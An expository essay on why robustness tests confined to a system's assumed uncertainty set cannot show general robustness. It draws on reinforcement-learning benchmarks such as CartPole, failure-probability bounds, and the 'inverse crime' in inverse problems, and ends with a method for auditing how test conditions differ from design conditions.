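# Robustness evaluations that only test inside the assumed uncertainty set

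## Robustness claims and the conditions they assume

An AI system is robust if it keeps working when conditions change, such as when a robot's floor turns slippery, a camera picks up noise, or a user words a request in an odd way. Developers cannot prepare for every change, so they choose a set of conditions, train the system to cope with those, and test whether it does. They often draw the test conditions from the same set, so a good result shows that the system handles the conditions they thought of, but not whether those include the ones it will face in use.

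A small example comes from CartPole, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward), in which a controller pushes a cart left or right along a track to balance a pole hinged on top. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, trained controllers on poles between 0.35 and 0.75 meters long. They tested the controllers on four lengths inside that range (0.37, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.71 m) and on lengths outside it, from 0.06 to 0.12 m and from 0.92 to 1.32 m. With ordinary training, which keeps the pole length fixed within each episode, performance on the long poles tended to peak early, drop around the midpoint of training and recover poorly. They attribute this to the controller specializing in its training range.

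A certifier who tests only the four lengths inside the range would not see the controller's score fall on a long pole, and could certify the controller as "robust to changes in pole length" using only correct numbers.

### Basic terms

The nominal condition is the single unperturbed condition that designers build around. For CartPole, it might be a pole of length 0.5, the default in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018). The assumed set, which much of the technical literature calls the uncertainty set, contains the conditions or perturbations that designers assume the system may meet and design or train it to withstand. Packer and colleagues varied the pole's length from 0.25 to 0.75, its mass from 0.05 to 0.5 and the force pushing the cart from 5 to 15, so their assumed set was a three-dimensional box.

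A perturbation family contains all the perturbations that one mechanism can produce, at any strength. Changes in pole length are one family, and noise in the controller's actions is another. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) trained only on the nominal CartPole, then tested changes in pole length, push force and action noise separately. The training method's best setting against action noise differed from its best setting against the other two.

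An in-set test uses conditions from the assumed set, and an out-of-set test uses conditions from outside it. A condition can lie outside the set by range, like the 1.32 m pole. It can also lie outside by family. In the cart-pole experiment of *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), the training conditions covered a box of pole masses and pole lengths, but some tests changed gravity, which the box did not include. A condition can also lie outside by source, as when designers work from a simulator and the test conditions come from a real machine. A held-out family is a whole family that developers keep out of design, training and tuning and use only for testing.

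A system does not necessarily fail outside its assumed set, but its performance there can range from excellent to very poor, so it has to be measured. In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), controllers trained on pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55, with a limit on how much information could flow through the network, reached the best possible score on poles as long as 6.8. Packer and colleagues got mixed results with two standard algorithms. A2C succeeded in 100% of CartPole episodes inside the assumed set and scored 93.63% on their extrapolation measure, which combines three pairings of narrower training with wider tests. PPO averaged 70.57% inside the set and 48.37% on extrapolation across six tasks.

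### The form of a robustness claim

A full robustness claim has the form "system S keeps performance above level L for every condition in set U." In symbols, J(S, u) > L for every u in U, where J(S, u) is the performance of S under condition u.

The claim depends on U as much as on S. Almost any working controller satisfies it if U contains only the nominal condition, and no controller does if U is wide enough. Control engineers have long treated U as part of the problem. In MIT OpenCourseWare's control-theory notes, the study of robust stability begins with the explicit assumption that the actual plant (the physical system under control) belongs to some uncertainty set.

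Reports of robustness results tend to leave out the uncertainty set they assume. In the abstract of *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) write that their method makes a controller robust "against all possible attacks". Their problem statement defines an attack as a change to the observed state that moves no coordinate by more than a fixed amount ε. The uncertainty set U therefore excludes sensor errors larger than ε. It also excludes a motor that weakens with age, since that changes the machine rather than the observation. Under limitations, they write that they generally cannot show safety if the real system differs from the model. Someone who reads only the abstract gets a much broader claim than the full paper makes.

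Official definitions can also encourage robustness claims that leave out their conditions. arc42, a website on software quality, quotes the standard ISO/IEC 25059 as defining an AI system's robustness by how well it maintains functional correctness "under any circumstances". That wording does not limit the claim to an uncertainty set U, and no finite test could support a claim that broad.

Stating the conditions behind a robustness claim is not hard. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for a buyer, such as a telecom operator, who receives a controller as a sealed program and cannot inspect it. The buyer adds noise to the controller's observations and actions, each at a series of intensities, and runs many independent episodes at each combination. From the number of failures, the buyer computes an upper confidence bound on the true failure probability, and certifies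 a combination only if the bound stays below a chosen threshold, such as 5%. The certificate therefore lists the combinations of noise intensities under which the operator may use the controller, called its operational design domain.

The outside probability, δ, is the probability that a condition met in deployment lies outside the assumed set U. A robustness claim about U covers deployment only to the extent that δ is small, and the claim itself does not include a value for δ.

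### Worst case and average case

Developers build U into training in two main ways, each with its own objective. In both, π is a policy, the rule a controller uses to turn observations into actions, and J(π, u) is the policy's expected return, the average total reward it earns under condition u.

The worst-case objective is to choose the policy that maximizes the minimum return over U:

max over π of [ min over u in U of J(π, u) ]

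The average-case objective is to choose the policy with the highest mean return when conditions come from a probability distribution q over U:

max over π of [ mean over u drawn from q of J(π, u) ]

In an invented example, controller A scores 500, 500, 500 and 100 on four pole lengths, and controller B scores 350 on all four. A has the higher mean, 400, but its minimum is 100. If the level L is 300, only B's scores support a claim about every condition in U.

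Average and worst-case performance also diverge in practice. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) trained five simulated robots by several methods and scored each method on a scale where ordinary training gets 0 and M2TD3, a leading worst-case method, gets 1. Domain randomization, which optimizes average performance, scored 0.52 on worst-case performance and 1.68 on average performance. RARL, another worst-case method, did better than ordinary training in the worst case (0.33) but worse on average (−0.3). Scores varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they show that a report giving only a mean does not establish worst-case performance.

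In adversarial training, an adversary, usually another optimization procedure, searches U for the perturbation that harms the system most. The system then trains on that perturbation, and the two steps repeat. In image classification and similar tasks, each input x has its own set U(x), and the adversary may pick any point in it, as *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) describes. The adversary never searches outside U, and it may not search all of U either, because finding the true worst case is often intractable and developers settle for an approximate attack. Wendl and colleagues trained controllers against two such attacks and found that they did better than ordinary controllers against the attack they had trained on. This advantage disappeared when the researchers computed a guaranteed lower bound on performance over the whole set, which showed that the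 controllers could handle only a smaller set than the one assumed.

Domain randomization trains a policy for average performance over U. Before each practice episode, the simulator draws new parameters from U, typically with equal probability across each range. A harsh combination of parameters that comes up once in a thousand episodes has little influence on the policy. The developer therefore assumes both which conditions can occur and how often each occurs, and a change in either can invalidate the result. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) compared domain randomization with worst-case training, using the same three perturbations for each. Worst-case training performed much better on both tasks tested, CartPole and a swinging pendulum.

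### Where assumed sets come from

Most uncertainty sets seem to come from engineering judgement. Mankowitz and colleagues describe it as common practice to select both the uncertainty set and the unseen test conditions by hand, and they rightly note that practitioners often know their domain well. But judgement can serve purposes other than predicting deployment conditions. Packer and colleagues chose their ranges by hand so that a policy trained at the default values would struggle inside those ranges and fail outside them. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark that separates good algorithms from bad ones, but it doesn't help predict which poles a real cart will have to balance.

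The choice of uncertainty set also affects the score. For the pendulum, Mankowitz and colleagues began with arm lengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m in the assumed set and tested on 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 m. They then replaced the 1.2 with 1.3, 1.4 and 2.0 in turn and kept the test lengths the same. Performance improved as the replacement approached the test lengths. The algorithm did not change, so the gain came from a better guess about the test lengths.

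Measured data can make an uncertainty set easier to justify. Wendl and colleagues point to reachset conformance, a family of methods for fitting a model so that the range of behavior it allows contains every measurement taken from the real system. I expect most engineers would prefer this where it is practical.

 This is probably the best-grounded of the sources, though measurements cover only the machines and the days on which somebody took them.

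Researchers choose uncertainty sets partly for convenience. Wendl and colleagues represent uncertainty with zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides, because pushing them through a neural network takes little computation. Much of the theory of worst-case reinforcement learning relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the worst behavior can be chosen independently for every state and action. Under that assumption, a pole could in effect be long at one moment and short at the next. Zouitine and colleagues note that most real situations do not fit it. GS and colleagues inject noise into observations and actions partly because this avoids building a new physics simulator.

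Some uncertainty sets include only what a simulator lets users change. Zouitine and colleagues built theirs from adjustable parameters in the physics engine MuJoCo, such as friction and the masses of body parts, and based the ranges on earlier papers. If the simulator has no setting for a fraying cable, the set leaves that fault out, however common it is in the factory. Reused ranges may also not fit the system they describe. In one of the suite's tasks, a one-legged hopping robot has a reference torso mass of 3.53, but the range for that mass stops at 3.0, so the nominal condition, which should be near the middle of the set, lies outside it.

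### Overfitting and contamination

Two better-known problems resemble this one but are handled differently. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new examples from the same distribution, so testing on such examples reveals the problem. In test-set contamination, test items have leaked into the training data, so the model may score well by recalling them. Evaluators then remove the leaked items or write new ones.

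An in-set test can guard against both memorization and leakage by using environments the policy has never met. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) describes a method that samples environments from an unknown distribution, trains a policy on one part of the sample and uses the other part to compute a performance guarantee. The guarantee covers unseen environments from that same distribution. It no longer applies after a distribution shift, when the system meets conditions that differ from those in training.

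The CartPole experiment also tested the policy on conditions it had not been trained on. For ordinary training, Mráz and Biedenkapp used seven pole lengths (0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.75 m), and none of their four in-range test lengths is among them. When they explain the policy's trouble with long poles, they use "overfitting" to mean that it specialized in a range of conditions. Testing more new lengths between 0.35 and 0.75 m would not have revealed this specialization.

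## What a passed test inside the assumed set shows

An in-set test cannot tell a specialized controller from a generally robust one, because both do well inside the assumed set. Set out as an argument:

1. Designers choose an assumed set U and build the system to withstand the conditions in it.
2. Evaluators draw all their test conditions from U.
3. The system passes.
4. A system that is robust only inside U would be about as likely to pass as one that is robust generally.
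5. A result that is about equally likely under two hypotheses gives no reason to prefer either of them.
6. So the pass gives no reason to think that the system is robust generally rather than only inside U.

Using a passed test to conclude that the system will be robust in use is circular. The conclusion also requires deployment conditions to lie inside U, and the only support for that is a test whose designers assumed U. How often a warehouse floor gets wet doesn't affect a simulator result, so a pass is equally likely whether U covers half of deployment conditions or nearly all of them.

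The fourth premise, that both kinds of system are about equally likely to pass, is the most open to dispute. Scores inside U are sometimes evidence of how a system performs outside it. If a controller's return falls steadily as the pole lengthens toward 0.75 m, an evaluator has some reason to expect poor performance at 0.9 m. But a controller's return can also stay steady up to the edge of U and collapse beyond it, and a pass/fail result doesn't record the trend anyway. A system tuned tightly to U may even outscore a more general one there, in which case an excellent score inside U is slight evidence of specialization.

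### The argument in numbers

Suppose that before testing, an evaluator assigns probability 0.3 to the system being robust generally, 0.3 to its being robust only in U, and 0.4 to its being fragile, meaning that it often fails even inside U. Both kinds of robust system always pass the in-set test, and a fragile one passes with probability 0.1. To update on a pass using Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies each prior by the probability of a pass in that case, then divides by the total probability of a pass, which is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.04 = 0.64.

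| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a pass | After one pass | After two independent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust generally | 0.3 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Robust only in U | 0.3 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Fragile | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The pass raises the probability of general robustness from 0.3 to 0.47 because it nearly rules out fragility. But general robustness and robustness only in U were equally likely before the test, and they stay equally likely after any number of passes inside U, so neither probability can rise above 0.5.

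An out-of-set test can shift those odds. Suppose a generally robust system passes it with probability 0.9, a system robust only in U with probability 0.2, and a fragile one with probability 0.05. After one in-set pass and one out-of-set pass, the probability that the system is generally robust is 0.81, and the probability that it is robust only in U is 0.18.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from a model. The evidence from a clean result depends on how often the procedure provokes harm from an unsafe model compared with a safe one. If it does so 90% of the time with both, a clean result is no evidence about which model was tested. If the rates are 90% for the unsafe model and 10% for the safe one, a single clean result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine.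 Passing in-set tests is similarly almost no evidence about whether a system is robust in general or only in U, because both kinds of system almost never fail them.

### A bound on failure in deployment

The outside probability δ puts a number on the gap. Every condition met in deployment lies either inside U or outside it, so

P(failure) = (1 − δ) × P(failure inside U) + δ × P(failure outside U)

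In-set tests can supply an upper limit, u, on the probability of failure inside U. They supply nothing for conditions outside, where the only safe value is 1. That gives

P(failure) ≤ (1 − δ)u + δ

A system with failure probability p passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When a system passes every test, the 95% upper limit u is the value of p that gives this result a probability of only 5%, so (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, u is close to 3/n.

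Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an upper limit of 0.139 for an AI evaluation with no false admissions in 20 components, while the rule of three would give 0.15. The paper adds that the limit is not guaranteed to hold for unseen classes of component or under shifted conditions.

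With δ at 0.02, the bound behaves like this:

| In-set tests, all passed | u (95% confidence) | Bound on failure in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.0298 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.0210 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0201 |

Increasing the number of tests from 3,000 to 30,000 lowers the bound by less than 0.001, and no number of in-set tests can lower it below 0.02. Halving δ to 0.01 would lower it to about 0.011 with the original 3,000 tests. The value of δ has to come from other evidence, such as logs of the conditions that deployed systems meet. If that evidence also gives only a 95% upper limit, both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence.

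The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the system fails under every condition outside U. Some of the CartPole controllers described earlier coped with poles many times longer than any in training. In-set tests cannot justify relaxing this assumption, but if out-of-set tests showed that the system fails in at most a quarter of the conditions it meets outside U, the bound for 3,000 in-set tests would fall from 0.021 to about 0.006.

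### The sampling assumption

The limit u applies to deployment only if the tests follow deployment frequencies within U. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) states this condition for safety software that acts on demand. If the software handles 4,602 demands without failure, an assessor can claim with 99% confidence that its failure probability is below 0.001. The claim assumes that the checks on the results catch every failure and that each test case is as likely to come up as in operational use. Such testing is feasible for some systems. The software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was tested extensively with representative demands after the reactor was licensed, and the results supported a failure probability of 0.001.

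Robustness tests often sample conditions at different frequencies from those in deployment. Evaluators may step through a grid of values, or sample each range uniformly, as domain randomization does. For example, a warehouse robot might be tested on wet floors 1% of the time, while the real warehouse has them 30% of the time. If the robot never fails on dry floors and fails on 2% of wet ones, it has a 55% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. That would give a u of 0.001, but its failure rate in the warehouse would be 0.006. δ does not account for this error, because wet floors are inside U.

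The evaluator can allow for the mismatch by using total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) notes that if the test and deployment distributions differ by at most τ, the risk estimate is off by at most τ times the largest possible loss. If a failure counts as a loss of 1, the evaluator adds τ to u. In the warehouse τ is 0.29, so the corrected limit is 0.291, which is valid but too loose to be very useful. Tests confined to U give no probability to conditions outside it, while deployment gives them probability δ, so the total variation between test and deployment is at least δ.

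The sampling assumption matters even for methods that target failures nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next output contains a new kind of failure. A developer can check the bound after every test and stop once it is low enough, whereas the rule of three assumes a number of tests fixed in advance. The basic procedure draws inputs at random from the deployment distribution, and an extension handles tests from a different one. In general, reweighting can correct for conditions that are too rare in testing, but not for those that are missing entirely.

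Doubt about any of these assumptions affects the calculation much as δ does. Bishop and colleagues examine how safety assessors who are 99% confident that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁵ may informally treat a weaker bound of 10⁻³ as certain. If the remaining 1% of doubt includes the possibility that the system always fails, the overall probability of failure could be about 0.01, ten times the supposedly cautious bound.

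### The inverse crime

Mathematicians who study inverse problems named a version of this circularity decades ago. In an inverse problem, researchers work out a cause from its measured effects, such as the inside of a body from X-ray readings. They need a forward model, which computes the readings a given body would produce, and a reconstruction method, which works back from the readings to the body. They rarely know exactly what the inside of a patient looks like, so they often test on synthetic data, made by applying a forward model to an image they chose.

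The inverse crime is to use the same model to generate test data and to reconstruct from it. In the course notes *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime*, a tester picks an image x, computes the data y = Kx, and then reconstructs x from y with the same operator K. If K describes the scanner wrongly, a real scan will differ from Kx, but the test can't reveal the error because all its data were computed with K.

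Colton and Kress coined the term "inverse crime" in a 1992 textbook on scattering. They wanted to avoid "trivial inversion" and said that synthetic data must come from a solver with "no connection to the inverse solver" (quoted in Wirgin, 2004, *The inverse crime*).

Wirgin disputes this with small examples of recovering one number from one measurement. In one, a wave reflects off a flat mirror, and the task is to find the mirror's position. Using the same exact model to generate and invert the data gives the true position, but also infinitely many false ones at regular intervals. So the inversion is not trivial, and the test exposes a real ambiguity, which a second measurement at another frequency removes.

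Another example uses one model to generate the data and a different one to invert them. The data follow the quadratic a₁φ + a₂φ², where φ is the true value, and the inversion assumes the straight line a₁ε, where ε is the recovered value. This gives ε = φ + (a₂/a₁)φ². If a₂/a₁ is 0.2 and φ is 0.5, the method returns 0.55, which is 10% too high. Wirgin concludes that anyone who wants a very accurate answer should not choose unconnected models.

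The mirror example is convincing, but this last conclusion seems mistaken as advice about testing. A same-model test of the straight-line method would show no error. If nature follows the quadratic formula, the method will be 10% off in use whether or not the tester finds out beforehand. Wirgin also observes that nobody knows which model produced real data, which is a good reason to test with a model unlike one's own.

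Researchers disagree about how much an inverse crime inflates a method's results. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) counts simulated training pairs as an inverse crime but describes the effect on results as often small. *AdjointFlow* (2026) supports that view. It took a method trained on data from an 8th-order solver, where a higher order means a finer approximation, and tested it on data from 4th- and 6th-order solvers. Performance barely changed, except on one of three datasets with the 4th-order solver. This was a fairly easy test, though, because all the solvers approximate the same physics.

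Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit data crimes*, found a much larger effect in magnetic resonance imaging. Public databases often contain images that have already undergone undisclosed processing, which artificially improved the results of three well-known algorithms by up to 48%.

The usual precaution is to generate the test data at a finer resolution than the reconstruction. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) computed its test data at a resolution of 256 and reconstructed images at 128. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020), on inferring asteroid shapes from observations, argues that this is not enough, and that the noise, light scattering and surface description should also differ between the simulation and the reconstruction. It adds that even then, simulations will probably make the method look better than it is, because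 nature varies more than modelers imagine.

An inverse crime is harder to define for learned methods. Aspri, Korolev and Scherzer (2019), in *Data driven regularization by projection*, used the same Matlab function to generate their training and test data. They argue that this is not an inverse crime because their method learns from examples and never uses the function itself. That is arguably right under the literal definition, but the method still picks up the function's assumptions from the examples, so the test is in-set. They add that in real applications the training data and new measurements may come from the same device. That may be true, and δ would then be small, but their test gives no evidence for it.

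The best-known defense is that a same-model test can still rank methods against each other. In *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks* (2015), Zhao, Gallo and colleagues trained networks to sharpen images using several loss functions, the formulas that score a network's errors during training. They made the training and test images with the same blurring process and acknowledged that this is arguably an inverse crime. They argued that a different blur might lower every score but should not change how the losses compare. To check, they widened the blur from 3 pixels to 5. The scores below use MS-SSIM, a measure of image similarity on which 1 is perfect.

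| Training loss | 3-pixel blur | 5-pixel blur |
|---|---|---|
| Mix (their proposal) | 0.9829 | 0.9752 |
| ℓ1 (absolute error) | 0.9826 | 0.9744 |
| ℓ2 (squared error) | 0.9816 | 0.9748 |

The proposed loss still ranked first, but ℓ1 and ℓ2 swapped places, and the proposed loss's score fell by 0.0077, more than twenty times its original lead over ℓ1. The defense therefore held only for the top position, and the gaps were small enough that chance could explain them.

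### What in-set tests are good for

In-set tests are still a fair way to compare systems. If several laboratories test their systems under the same published conditions, they can reproduce each other's results, and differences in score come from the systems rather than the test. The ranking holds for those conditions but may not hold for others.

In-set tests are also the easiest way to find bugs. Lionheart's *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* reviews electrical impedance tomography, which makes images by passing small currents through the body. It describes a same-model test without noise as the natural first step. A program that fails this test probably has something wrong with it. Lionheart asks for an independent forward model only after this step, along with blind trials to stop researchers from adjusting settings until the known answer appears.

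Some researchers commit the inverse crime on purpose for this reason. With complete and exact data, the reconstruction should match the true image up to rounding error, and *A Simple but Universal Fully Linearized ADMM Algorithm* uses that standard to check its solver. *Few-view single photon emission computed tomography (SPECT) reconstruction* (2012) began with exactly known models and then repeated the study with noise, which helps separate the method's own errors from those caused by noise.

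Researchers may keep relying on tests inside the assumed set after the debugging is done. CREWES, a seismic research group, calls modeled data essential for catching subtle coding errors but warns that academic development never ends, so researchers keep testing on synthetic data and lose sight of how real data differ. Labeling such tests clearly helps reduce this risk. *Unsupervised Deep Learning for Inverse Problems in Computed Tomography* (2025) describes its same-operator test as a best-case check of feasibility and reports a separate test on real measurements.

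Tests inside U are also useful for checking the optimizer. A more thorough search of U can find failures that the approximate search in adversarial training missed. The guaranteed bounds that Wendl and colleagues computed served a similar purpose.

An in-set test is the best way to refute a robustness claim. A single condition in U under which performance is L or lower disproves the claim that J(S, u) > L for every u in U. The developers cannot object that the condition was unfair, because they chose the set.

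Clean results can be strong evidence of a lower failure rate if the failures in question are common. Kaur uses 520 harmless responses to compare two possible harm rates, one twice the other. The clean result multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14 if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

### Whether any test escapes the circle

Someone might object that out-of-set tests have the same flaw, because their conditions come from another chosen set, V. If the system passes, it may be robust generally or only inside V and the assumed set U combined. Adding a third set would repeat the problem.

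No finite collection of tests can prove general robustness, but a test is circular only if it relies on the same assumptions as the design. If developers kept a set of conditions V out of design, training and tuning, a system that is robust only in the assumed set U has a real chance of failing on V. Testing on V can therefore provide evidence that U is too narrow, which testing inside U cannot. Once developers train on V, it becomes part of the assumed set and testing on it can no longer provide that evidence.

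Out-of-set tests can also shrink the part of deployment that remains untested. Suppose δ is 0.02 and V covers three quarters of the conditions outside U. If the tests sample U and V together at deployment frequencies, and there are enough of them to keep the failure limit at 0.001, the uncovered probability falls from 0.02 to 0.005 and the bound on failure falls from 0.021 to about 0.006.

If evaluators instead draw 3,000 conditions at random from actual use and the system passes on all of them, the limit of 0.001 applies to deployment as a whole and δ drops out of the calculation. The evaluators don't have to list the conditions beforehand, but they still have to assume that future use will resemble the period they sampled.

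Varied evidence helps most when its sources do not share mistakes. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modeled a safety argument that combines failure-free testing with formal verification, a proof that a program meets its specification. In one plausible example, adding the verification cut the doubt left by testing to a third. In other cases, fully supportive verification lowered overall confidence. The two kinds of evidence are not independent in their model, because an error in the specification can also mislead whoever judges the test results. An out-of-set test in the designers' own simulator has a similar weakness, since any error in the simulator's physics affects both the design and the test, but would not affect a test on a real machine.

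## Comparing the tested conditions with the design conditions

An auditor can often tell whether a robustness test stayed inside the assumed uncertainty set by comparing the conditions used to design or train the system with those used to test it. Both are usually listed in a paper's appendix or its configuration files. A condition described as "unseen" or "held-out" may still be inside the set, because a pole length can be missing from the training list and still lie between two lengths that are on it.

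The audit has five steps:

1. List every condition that shaped the system. This includes the training conditions, and also those on which the developers chose settings, compared versions or decided when to stop training.
2. List every test condition, with its numerical value.
3. Put both lists in the same units.
4. Grade each test condition by its distance from the design conditions.
5. Report the scores for each grade separately.

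Four grades are enough for most papers. The examples assume a cart-pole controller whose designers varied only the pole's length, from 0.35 to 0.75 m.

| Grade | What the test changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same range | A parameter varied in design, within its design range | A 0.60 m pole |
| Beyond the range | The same parameter, outside its design range | A 1.32 m pole |
| New parameter | Another physical setting of the same simulator | Stronger gravity |
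| New mechanism or source | Another kind of disturbance, or data from elsewhere | Sensor noise, or a real cart |

A test can be inside the assumed uncertainty set only if each parameter value is within the range used in the design. The auditor should also check how the values are combined. If the designers varied mass and friction one at a time, a test that changes both together lies outside the assumed set, even though each value is within its range.

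The grade describes how much a test shares with the design, not how difficult it is. A 1% change in gravity tests a new parameter but would cause problems for few controllers, while a pole ten times too long is only outside the design range but might make most of them fail. The audit should therefore also record the size of each change.

### A test built from the training set

Zouitine and colleagues made in-set testing the default in their RRLS suite. Its evaluation function takes an uncertainty set as input and returns test environments on a uniform grid over that set. The user chooses how finely to divide each parameter's range, so ten values for each of three parameters would give 1,000 environments.

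The suite's largest set for Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, varies floor friction from 0.1 to 4.0, torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0 and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6.0. Zouitine and colleagues trained each method ten times and reported these mean scores on the grid:

| Method | Training conditions | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (ordinary training) | Reference values only | 114 | 2,965 |
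| NR-MDP | Reference values, with an adversary disturbing the robot's actions | 16 | 1,501 |
| Domain randomization | Random draws from the set | 1,318 | 4,611 |
| M2TD3 | Values that an adversary picks from the set | 2,214 | 4,311 |

Every test of domain randomization and M2TD3 here is in the same range as training. Domain randomization also optimizes almost exactly the average score, and Zouitine and colleagues write that they expected it to win on that measure. Its average-score lead over M2TD3 on Walker is well within the variation between training runs. M2TD3's worst-case lead is larger but also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1,330.

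The same grid is an out-of-set test for the other two methods, because TD3 trained on a single combination of friction and masses and NR-MDP trained for a different kind of disturbance. The auditor therefore has to grade each method separately, and NR-MDP's low scores are little evidence of how it would handle the disturbances it trained for.

A grid can also miss the worst condition in the set, because that condition may lie between the tested points. Kim and Sreenath (2026) make the same point about training on a finite number of sampled models in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*.

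The evaluation function could also support out-of-set tests. An evaluator could train on friction up to 4.0, give the function a set that extends to 6.0, and report the results for environments above 4.0 separately.

### From extrapolation to interpolation

Mankowitz and colleagues tested beyond the range. In their pendulum experiment, described earlier, scores rose as the third training length approached the test lengths of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 m. Changing that length also changed the distance between training and test, and in one case the grade:

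| Third training length | Training range | Distance to the nearest test length | Grade of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.0–1.2 m | 0.3 m | Beyond the range |
| 1.3 m | 1.0–1.3 m | 0.2 m | Beyond the range |
| 1.4 m | 1.0–1.4 m | 0.1 m | Beyond the range |
| 2.0 m | 1.0–2.0 m | None (inside the range) | Same range |

With 2.0 m in training, the controller no longer has to extrapolate, because every test length lies between 1.1 m and 2.0 m, both of which it trained on. A good score then shows only that it can interpolate between them. The test lengths are still "unseen", so a reader who checks only whether training values are repeated in the test would miss the change.

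A controller can also perform poorly on test conditions inside its training range. In a similar cart-pole experiment, Mankowitz and colleagues set the third training length to 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m and tested on 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 m. Scores were near their best when the third length was close to the test lengths, but dropped when it was 3.5 m, even though the training range then included every test length. They suggest this was probably because the controller had become robust to pole lengths far from those tested.

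The distance between training and test conditions also affects comparisons with ordinary training. The ordinary controllers trained only in the nominal condition, which was the smallest value in each set. For the cart-pole, this was 0.5 m, about a quarter of the test lengths, while the robust controller's set extended to 2.1 m. When the researchers moved the nominal condition to the middle or longest length, the ordinary controller did about as well as the robust one. For the pendulum, the middle length was still far from the test lengths, and the robust controller kept a clear lead over an ordinary controller trained at that length.

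### When the assumed set misses the true environment

In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) deliberately gave controllers the wrong assumed set. Most of their controllers receive a set at the start of each episode, given as a center and a width for each parameter, and adapt their behavior to it. Some also estimate the unknown parameters from the robot's recent movements (system identification), so they can revise the set during the episode.

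The researchers placed the true value of every parameter past the edge of the set, by 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the distance from center to edge. Performance tended to fall faster for methods that took the set as given. These were two risk-averse methods, Set-EPOpt and Set-WCPG, and an ensemble of policies that each assumed different values from the set. Performance fell more slowly for plain system identification and for SIRSA, the researchers' own method, which combines system identification with risk-averse training, because both could identify values outside the set.

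In-set scores barely showed this difference. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the ensemble scored 3,988 in the worst case and plain system identification scored 3,774, a gap smaller than the margin of error.

Those in-set scores came from 20 "new" uncertainty sets, which had new centers but parameters from the same overall ranges as in training. One parameter, the probability that a joint ignores a command, already ranged from 0 to 1, so it could not be tested outside its range. An out-of-set test of joint failure would need a different fault, such as a joint that sticks.

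Another of their tests is harder to grade. They changed the half-cheetah's parameters every 50 steps, drawing each new value from the initial set. An auditor should record that each value was in the same range, but also that the change over time was a new mechanism, because the controllers had trained with parameters that stayed fixed throughout an episode.

### What later suites changed

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a much wider choice of disturbances. The benchmark has more than 60 tasks and can disturb a controller's observations, its actions or the environment. It can add random noise, let an adversary choose the disturbance, or change the robot's body or surroundings.

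They also defined an "in-training" evaluation setting, where the disturbance acts during both training and testing, and a "post-training" setting, where it acts only during testing. Scores for standard algorithms fell quickly as the noise grew, particularly in the post-training setting.

The post-training setting makes out-of-set testing easy, but Gu and colleagues used it only for standard algorithms. They tested the robust algorithms in the in-training setting, where those algorithms faced only disturbances that had also been present in training. One appendix figure is labeled "post-training" but shows controllers that trained with noisy rewards and then ran in an undisturbed environment, which is the reverse of the definition.

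Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, made the design conditions much easier to find. For each robust algorithm in their library, they record which kind of change it targets and whether it trains in deliberately altered environments. They then test under 273 configurations, which include delays and changes to observations, actions, physics and the appearance of the task. An auditor can separate an algorithm's results on the kind of change it targets from its other results, though a stricter test would exclude an entire kind of attack from training.

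The robust algorithms did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got much worse as the changes grew. An algorithm's stated target did not reliably predict where it would do well, which is a good reason to measure performance at every grade.

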